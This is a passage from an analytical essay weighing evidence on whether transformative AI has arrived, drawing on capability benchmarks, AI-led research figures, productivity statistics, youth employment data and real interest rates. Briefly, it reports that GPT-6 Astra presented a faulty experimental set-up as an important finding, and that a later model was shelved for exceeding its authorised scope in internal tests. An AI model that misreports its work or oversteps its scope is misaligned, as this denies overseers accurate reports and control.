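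METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this more directly. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β ln(h / t)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%.

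METR's first time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two values imply a β of about 0.58. On the same curve, the horizon at 99% would be about seven seconds. That estimate shouldn't be taken literally, because the curve is unreliable so far from the middle of the data, but the 50% horizon of nearly five hours is clearly a poor measure of what the model can do without supervision. Even 80% is a low standard for many jobs, such as bookkeeping, where it would mean getting one set of accounts in five wrong.

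The horizons have since grown quickly. The estimated 50% horizon reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so we can't tell how long the newest models' horizons are. Reliability is also improving. The UK AI Security Institute estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the 80% horizon doubles about every 4.2 months.

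Since success on freelance projects doesn't fall as the projects get longer, these horizons probably don't apply outside software and similar work. A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything that takes a person 16 hours.

### Research led by AI

Researchers can already test whether AI can do science alone, which is one part of the science condition. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their own AI research their models do.

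In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude directs the work under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, and it would be useful to see whether outside researchers would rate the work the same way.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, Claude leading that share of the work would not by itself make research vastly faster. Suppose the figure measures working time and the part Claude leads takes people no time. The other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would be at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Supervising Claude would reduce this gain, although Claude may also speed up the work that people lead.

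OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to progress from an intern to an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

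In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and authors who have spent months on a question may be hard to please, but they are also the people best able to spot a weak answer.

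Hong and colleagues describe a mistake that may help explain these rejections. In a pilot experiment at Epoch, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding. Astra otherwise ran the experiment competently, but it needs supervision if it can't tell a faulty set-up from a discovery.

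AI research is also a favourable case for automation, because the experiments run on computers and give results quickly. A model that could do all of it would still not meet the science condition, which concerns some other technology. Developing a fusion reactor, for example, involves building and testing physical equipment. But automated AI research might produce a later model that could do this too.

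The strongest evidence for AI as a researcher comes from mathematics, where nobody has to build anything and a computer can check many of the answers. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. A verified proof is valid whether or not the model understands it, though mathematicians will need time to judge how important the results are.

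### What the public can use

OpenAI hasn't released the model that wrote those manuscripts. So even if that model could fully replace a mathematician, it would not be evidence that transformative AI is already in the products people use. By autumn 2026 there were several such gaps between what a company's models could do and what its customers could buy.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with some of its abilities blocked. On the launch page, OpenAI reports that Astra, run without its usual safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In expert assessments, it also used previously unknown flaws to attack well-protected web browsers. Most customers can't use these abilities, because the public version reviews and repairs code but refuses to write a working attack. OpenAI plans to loosen these limits for defenders through a programme called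 Daybreak.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This also weakens the claim that transformative AI has arrived, since an employer can't leave a model to work on its own if it exceeds its instructions.

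A model may reach people slowly even after its release. OpenAI rolled Astra out to paid subscribers over several days, and the model was off for companies on the Enterprise plan until an administrator enabled it. Someone who tried a free chatbot once in 2024 and someone who uses Astra every day have used very different products, which partly explains why they disagree sharply about what AI can do.

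An unreleased model that speeds up a laboratory's research will affect people through later products, even if they never use the model itself. But results from restricted models are better evidence of what customers may have in a year than of what they have now.

### Firms that use AI and software that ships

Survey estimates of AI adoption vary as widely as the results of capability tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025 and that 70% used generative AI in at least one business function. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

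Both figures can be right because they count users differently. The Census Bureau surveys American businesses of every size, most of them small, and a family restaurant counts as much as a bank. Stanford's figure counts an organisation as a user if even one department uses AI at all. The Stanford report also found that use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, was still in single-digit percentages in nearly every business function. Agent use matters most for the work condition, because an agent that completes tasks is closer to replacing a worker than a chatbot that answers questions is.

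Programmers adopted AI early, so software is a good place to look for effects on output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

Several things could explain the difference. Someone has to review the code, decide what is worth building and fix what breaks, and AI may have sped up these steps much less than writing the code. Activity is also a poor measure of work if AI makes many small changes where a person would have made one. And extra releases won't raise total downloads much if people already have the software they want. A 30% increase in releases is still substantial, but Demirer and colleagues' result means that a measure of how much code AI writes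 will greatly exaggerate how much more software people get.

Brand and Burnham expect other office jobs to change as programming has, with workers spending less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking them. They think even a perfect score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could replace whole professions, because the tests leave out company policy, strategy and the conversations in which people work out what they want.

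### Is general intelligence already here?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI despite these shortcomings. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it to do almost any calculation, and later computers were better versions of the same kind of machine.

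Agüera y Arcas and Norvig base their case on five kinds of generality. Language models can discuss any topic that people have written about online, and they can perform many tasks, from summarising to customer service. They can work with images and sound as well as text, and they can converse in dozens of languages. Finally, they can learn a new task from a description or a few examples, so a user can give a model a task that its developers never thought of. The two writers consider this last ability especially important.

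Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argued in a *Nature* comment that current models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. A reasonable standard can't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no human would meet it. This is a fair reply to critics who treat each new mistake as proof that a model isn't intelligent. It doesn't help an employer much, though, because a generally intelligent person may still be unable to do a particular job.

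Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of language models, has long held that they learn to sound human without knowing what they are saying. He thinks a robust AI will also need a way to manipulate symbols according to rules. In September 2026, he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would distinguish two versions of this criticism. A critic might mean that a system without symbolic machinery can't count as AGI however well it performs, which they reject because they think a good test should be enough. Or the critic might predict that such a system will fail at certain tasks, which we can check by giving it those tasks. Marcus's view is most useful when he makes predictions of this second kind. A missing wall in a floor plan matters to the client, but if the plan is excellent, the client has no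 reason to care whether the program that drew it used symbols.

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test measures how well AI learns unfamiliar tasks. The AI has to work out the rules of simple games without instructions, and people can solve all of the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model remembers. Claude Opus 5, released in July, had scored about 30%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, once frontier AI has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

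The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher score may be more relevant to what a product can do, because customers use the model together with the software around it. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI. Learning a small game from scratch is an important part of intelligence, and earlier models were very bad at it. But a game has clear goals and the player quickly sees when an action fails, whereas an architect may not learn of a mistake until construction starts.

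These arguments are mostly not about Karnofsky's conditions. Agüera y Arcas, Norvig and Chen's group make a claim about the breadth of a model's abilities, which is weaker than the work condition because it sets no standard for reliability or cost. ARC Prize measures how efficiently a model learns, which would matter for both work and science but wouldn't settle either. Marcus's objection is partly about reliability, which bears on the work condition, and partly about how a mind has to be built, which is irrelevant to all of the conditions.

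Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that he doesn't think it matters whether models are generally intelligent. The article suggests looking at quality and at cost per task instead, which is close to what the work condition requires. A model could have all five kinds of generality and still do unacceptable work on five out of six freelance projects.

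## Growth, productivity, jobs and interest rates as evidence

Tests of tasks and projects show what a product can do for one client or employer, while national statistics cover the whole economy, including effects that no researcher thought to test. If AI caused a transition comparable to the industrial revolution, output per hour of work would eventually grow much faster than before, and more of a country's income would probably go to the owners of machines and software. But statistics don't show what caused a change. They can also miss one that is under way, because they leave out most of the value of free services and because firms may take years to reorganise around a new technology.

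### How fast growth would have to be

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that trend growth in output per head in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, despite steam engines, electricity and computers. The thresholds people propose for AI are far higher. The 2021 forum discussion used 10% growth in world output. The economist William Nordhaus used 20% in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), and Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used 30% in a 2021 report on what he called explosive growth. Output doubles in 23 years at 3% growth, in about seven at 10%, in under four at 20% and in less than three at 30%.

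These thresholds make more sense for rich countries than for poor ones. China grew by about 10% a year for three decades, largely by adopting methods that other countries already had. But if a rich country's growth rose from 2% to 5% and stayed there, its output would double every 14 years instead of every 35, and the country would still meet none of the three thresholds.

### Nordhaus's six tests

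Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear before growth takes off. His model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and similar equipment). Computers improve quickly, while the number of workers grows slowly or not at all. Whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using more than 1% more computing per worker, the elasticity is above one and computing takes a growing share of spending. Growth then accelerates because the economy relies increasingly on its fastest-improving input. If the elasticity is below one, computing's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and the supply of labour limits growth.

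In one simulation, where computing improved by 10% a year and the elasticity was 1.25, growth became explosive after about 70 years. However, Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that the rate of innovation never changed.

The model suggests six tests, which Nordhaus applied to American data up to about 2015:

- **Can capital easily replace labour?** Estimates of the elasticity were close to one, and Nordhaus could not tell whether it was above or below. He called the result ambiguous.
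- **Is productivity growth rising?** No. It peaked in the 1950s and averaged about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014, counting only output that more labour or capital could not explain.
- **Is capital's share of income rising?** Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth took off once this share passed 80%, which at that pace would happen around 2100.
- **Is capital growing ever faster relative to output?** No. The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960.
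- **Is information capital a rising share of all capital?** Yes, but on the existing trend it would not dominate for more than a century.
- **Do the statistics miss rapid progress in computing?** If they did, industries that use computers should show large unexplained gains in productivity. Nordhaus found no broad gains of this kind.

He concluded that the singularity was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates this work every month. It keeps the tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It drops the elasticity and the unmeasured gains because nobody publishes reliable, regular estimates of them. It also drops the capital-output ratio because a real transformation might push it either up or down. The lab added indicators of its own, bringing the total to 12, and rated them as follows on July 1, 2026.

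| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in output per hour; growth in total factor productivity; growth in energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |

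The lab sees "no decisive evidence" of transformation. It rates an indicator "strong" if it is at or above the 95th percentile of what the lab's simulations of the older data produce, and "mild" if it is at or above the 80th. Six of the 12 indicators rate at least mild, while we would expect two or three to do so by chance. But several of the indicators measure nearly the same thing, so they are likely to rise together.

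A more important issue is that the lab's simulations assume each series stopped trending in 2010, so a series that kept rising as before counts as evidence. The lab did this deliberately, because a trend that persists could be part of a transformation. However, both strong ratings went to series that continued an upward trend from long before ChatGPT. All three measures of growth in output and productivity, which a transformation would have to raise, are rated neutral.

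Capital's share has risen further since July. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. At the pace Nordhaus measured, capital's share would take another 70 years to rise from 47% to 80%, so his estimate of about 2100 has hardly changed.

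### The share of the economy times the saving

A simple accounting rule helps to show how large an effect AI could have. If a technology lowers the cost of some activity, the first-order gain in national output is

gain ≈ s × c

where s is the activity's share of the economy and c is the proportion of its cost that the technology saves. Suppose clerical work accounts for 6% of an economy and AI allows firms to do it for a third less. The gain is 0.06 × 0.33, or about 2%. If firms take ten years to make the change, it adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth and then stops.

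The rule explains why a huge improvement in one activity can have a modest effect overall. In an example from The Gradient, an economy produces only essays and buildings, and AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction. If each activity starts with half the costs, and people want essays and buildings in the same proportions as before, total costs fall by 49.5% and output only about doubles. Making writing a million times faster would add almost nothing to that, because construction would still cost the same.

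By the same rule, raising growth from 3% to 10% a year would require new savings worth 7% of output every year. AI could achieve this by halving costs in a different seventh of the economy each year, but after seven years it would have halved costs everywhere. Growth could continue at that rate only if AI kept improving activities it had already changed, created valuable new ones or sped up invention. The rule leaves out the last two possibilities, which are what people who expect explosive growth have in mind.

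### What American railroads saved

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel applied this kind of accounting to railroads, which many people considered indispensable. He ran a removal test on a whole country by asking what it would have cost to carry the freight of 1890 by river, canal and wagon instead. Boats were cheap but slow, and ice stopped them in winter, so he added the cost of keeping larger stocks of goods in warehouses.

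Railroads saved about 2.7% of national output by carrying farm products, or less if Americans would otherwise have dug more canals and improved their roads. Fogel put the saving for all freight at under 5%. The Gradient concludes that railroads had little impact on growth because they were only slightly better than their substitutes, and suggests that many uses of language models are similar.

Later work weakens that lesson. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg estimated that American productivity in 1890 would have been roughly a quarter lower without railroads. The estimates differ so much mainly because Fogel's method assumes that workers and money were already where they could produce the most. If they were not, a railroad that let a remote county expand its factories could add far more to output than it saved on freight. Fogel's calculation also excluded passengers.

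The rule can also be misleading if someone applies it too early. Nick von Tunzelmann, another economic historian, estimated that James Watt's steam engines saved Britain only about 0.2% of its national income in 1800. Muehlhauser thought the effects of the industrial revolution might have been locked in ten years later. So a small saving today is good evidence about AI's present effect, but not about its future effect.

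### Acemoglu's forecast

The economist Daron Acemoglu used the rule to forecast AI's effect over ten years in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). About 20% of the work in the American economy was exposed to AI, and he assumed that employers would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within the decade, which comes to 4.6% of all work. Experiments with early chatbots suggested a 27% saving on labour. Since labour is only part of the cost of a task, this became a saving of about 14% overall. The result is

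0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity, the output that more labour and capital cannot explain. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments had used tasks that were easy to learn and easy to judge.

The effect Acemoglu predicted, less than 0.07 percentage points a year, is too small for national statistics to confirm or refute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in output per hour in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.4%, and three months later the bureau revised it to 2.1%. That revision was more than ten times the predicted yearly effect.

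It is better to check the numbers Acemoglu put into the formula. In 2025 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated from workers' own reports that generative AI was saving 1.6% of all work hours in the United States. They calculated that this might have raised output per hour by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. If they were right, AI had raised productivity more in three years than Acemoglu expected it to in ten, even allowing for the difference between the two measures of productivity.

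Workers may overestimate the time they save, though. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Workers may also spend the saved time on things that don't increase output. The tools have improved much since both studies, and models now do whole tasks that the chatbots in Acemoglu's sources could only help with. His 23% figure came from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to AI agents. For these reasons his forecast looks too low, although no one has observed growth above it.

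### Why the figures can lag

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by only about 1.5% a year since 1973, despite rapid improvements in computers. Growth rose to nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004 before slowing again, and many economists credited information technology with much of the increase.

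Paul David, an economic historian, compared computers to electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts and belts that ran through the building. Each machine had to stand close to a shaft, and all the shafts turned even if only one machine was in use. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved little as long as the shafts stayed. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could put up light, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest.

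Owners had little reason to demolish old factories that still worked. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. Productivity growth in manufacturing accelerated sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this into a general theory in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To use a new technology well, a firm has to retrain its staff, redesign its work and build up useful data. Most of this investment doesn't appear in the national accounts. Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells $10 million of goods a year, and then assigns ten workers to redesign how it operates. Sales fall to $9 million. Measured output per worker drops by 10%, although the ten workers are producing something valuable.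 Three years later the ten are back at their usual jobs and the firm sells $13 million. Measured productivity now looks better than it should, because the statistics count the extra sales but not the earlier investment that made them possible. A graph of measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J.

"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that American productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017, after adjusting for uncounted investments linked to computer hardware and software. The paper uses firms' stock market values to infer the size of those investments, so the adjustment would be too large if investors were too optimistic about technology companies.

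### What would show that the effect is not just late

Arithmetic limits how much growth the J-curve can hide and for how long. If the true growth rate is 5% and the statistics show 2%, unmeasured investment must rise by about 3% of output every year. After five years it would have risen by 15% of output, slightly more than American businesses report spending on buildings, equipment, software and research combined. Firms could not divert that much of their employees' time to unmeasured investment without anyone noticing. It is much more plausible that half a percentage point of growth a year goes unmeasured.

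The theory also predicts that firms that adopted AI early and paid for the reorganisation will see their measured productivity recover first. If, after five to ten years, they were no more productive than similar firms that had done neither, that would be strong evidence against the claim of a delay. It would also count against the claim if firms stopped reorganising and productivity still did not rise, because under the J-curve measured productivity recovers once the unmeasured investment slows.

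It is harder to say how long to wait. A defender who allows AI the 40 years that electricity took will not have to concede until the 2060s, but AI might shorten the delay. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs say in *Transformative AI and Firms* that new systems and other intangible capital typically take many years to build, but that AI agents could speed this up by building their own. Redesigning work, writing training material and organising data are mostly office tasks, so someone who believes AI can already do most office work can't also expect this reorganisation to take as long as rebuilding America's factories did.

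### The value of free services

National accounts record what people pay, so they include the advertising, subscriptions and investment that support a free chatbot, but not its value to someone who uses it to understand a medical letter.

Economists can estimate this value by asking people how much money they would accept to give the service up, and sometimes making them go through with it. Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers found in 2019 that the median American would want about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, and about $48 to go without Facebook for a month. Collis and Brynjolfsson later estimated that generative AI gave American adults $97 billion of value they didn't pay for in 2024, based on 82 million users who would want an average of $98 to give it up for a month.

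That is about 0.3% of the American economy, and it has probably grown with the number of users. It is large for a new product but far too small to amount to an unmeasured industrial revolution. Such figures are also hard to compare with output, because people value most things they buy at more than the price. A household might pay $500 a year for water and refuse $50,000 to go without it. Counting the unpaid value of chatbots but not of water would exaggerate AI's share of living standards. People also consider each service separately, so the $17,500 for search engines might fall sharply if they could still use a chatbot.

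### The latest American figures

American growth has recently been fast. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But a single quarter is weak evidence, because growth varies widely from one quarter to the next. It was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

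Productivity growth has been steadier over longer periods. Productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*. The Tribune reports that it grew at a 3.6% annual rate in the third quarter alone, a preliminary figure published before GDP was revised up. It also reports average growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The extra 0.7 points a year have raised output per hour nearly 5% above the earlier trend.

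AI can't explain all of the speedup, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT and includes a pandemic that closed many low-productivity businesses. The 2.2% rate is also close to the long-run average of about 2% given in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist*. Its estimate for 2025 is 1.9%, far below the gains of the internet boom. According to the same article, output has outgrown employment by at least two points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, so this gap is weak evidence of automation. In Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, economists and policymakers are still hoping for gains from AI spending.

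AI clearly affects growth through construction. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. The Nightly cites an estimate by Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of growth in the first half of 2025.

A figure like Furman's is easy to misread because investment can rise without adding to GDP. If a company fills a data centre with $10 billion of imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion, but GDP doesn't change because the accounts subtract imports. Rainey notes that imports of AI-related goods did hold down growth in the third quarter of 2026, and that data centres squeezed out home building. Without the data centres, some of the money and labour would have gone elsewhere. Construction also counts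 towards GDP even if the finished data centre is never useful. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that economists think investment could slow as investors question AI companies' valuations. A building boom can end without a transition having begun, as happened more than once with railways in the nineteenth century.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

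An effect on a particular group might not show up in national employment figures. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for one in the records of ADP, a large American payroll company, grouping workers by age and by how exposed their occupations were to AI. In 2025 they reported that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to that of young people in less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

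The pattern fits an AI explanation because beginners do more of the well-defined tasks that models handle best, while experienced workers know things about the firm and its customers that nobody has written down. The researchers also compared workers within the same company and month, which rules out a bad year at firms with many jobs exposed to AI as the cause.

But several other things happened at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies cut back after overhiring during the pandemic, and a change in US tax law made software development more expensive. Comparing workers within a firm does not fully remove these influences, since a company that needs to save money may stop hiring junior programmers before junior nurses. A gap that has continued to widen years later is harder to attribute to these events.

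Other studies have found smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out anything larger than a percent or two. In 2025 Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Both studies predate the current AI agents, and neither contradicts a fall in employment among young Americans, who make up a small part of the workforce.

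If about 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs and a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall is roughly 450,000 jobs, or 0.3% of national employment. This matters a great deal to the people affected and may be an early sign of something larger, but by itself it is well within the range of what ordinary technological change has done to particular occupations.

### What interest rates suggest

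Growth and employment figures describe what has already happened, while bond prices also depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post, and then in a paper, that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and would like to borrow. People who expect a catastrophe have little reason to save either. In both cases lenders would demand more and borrowers would offer more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula, which in a simple version is

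r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, expected growth is 1% and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2%. If people were instead certain of 20% growth, it would be 21%.

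Share prices are a worse test than interest rates because transformative AI could push them up or down. Rapid growth would raise companies' future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, and a catastrophe would wipe out those profits.

Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have since risen. Late in 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid slightly under 2% and 30-year ones about 2.5%. An earlier edition of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracker rated the ten-year real rate neutral. The July 2026 edition rates it as mild evidence, elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. The Federal Reserve's overnight rate was between 3.75% and 4% in early November 2026, according to Mutikani, but that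 rate is not adjusted for inflation and is little guide to the distant future.

Rates at this level are compatible with some belief in transformative AI. Suppose the numbers are the same as before and investors see a chance that incomes will grow about sevenfold in ten years.

| Chance of sevenfold growth | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 7.5% |

An interest rate of about 2% is very hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of transformative AI. A 5% chance would barely change the rate, because the formula gives little weight to money people receive when they are already rich. Ordinary changes in inflation or government borrowing could easily hide such a small effect.

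*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) argues that interest rates should react more strongly. In its model, AI redirects wages to whoever controls it, and each household's share of that control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete for wealth beforehand, which raises one-year rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. If the model is right, current rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

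Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect on rates depends on what kind of growth people expect. People who expect only more of today's goods have little reason to save for them. But if they expect AI to produce an expensive treatment that adds 30 healthy years to their lives, they might save much more, and rates could fall. Chow and colleagues can answer that real rates have tended to be higher in countries and periods with higher expected growth, though past growth never included anything so valuable.

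A risk of extinction lowers the average benefit of each dollar saved, because savings are useless if humanity doesn't survive. Some doubt that fear of extinction would make people spend more, since a person might plan only for the futures in which humanity survives. Planning that way may be sensible, but it doesn't change the average benefit of saving. A rise in interest rates would also be ambiguous evidence of transformative AI. Chatterji and colleagues expect the cost of capital to rise rapidly if transformative AI requires a lot of capital, but a boom in data centres would also raise it somewhat, even if the AI inside them were ordinary.

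Investors may also be wrong. Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks so can profit by borrowing at today's rates or betting against long-term bonds. But the profit might take years to arrive, and few investors can afford to lose money for that long. Investor error is the main weakness of using interest rates to test whether transformative AI is already here and has gone unnoticed, because bond traders would be among the people who had failed to notice. Low real rates show that traders don't expect explosive growth soon. They are well paid to be right, but they watch the same growth and productivity figures as everyone else.
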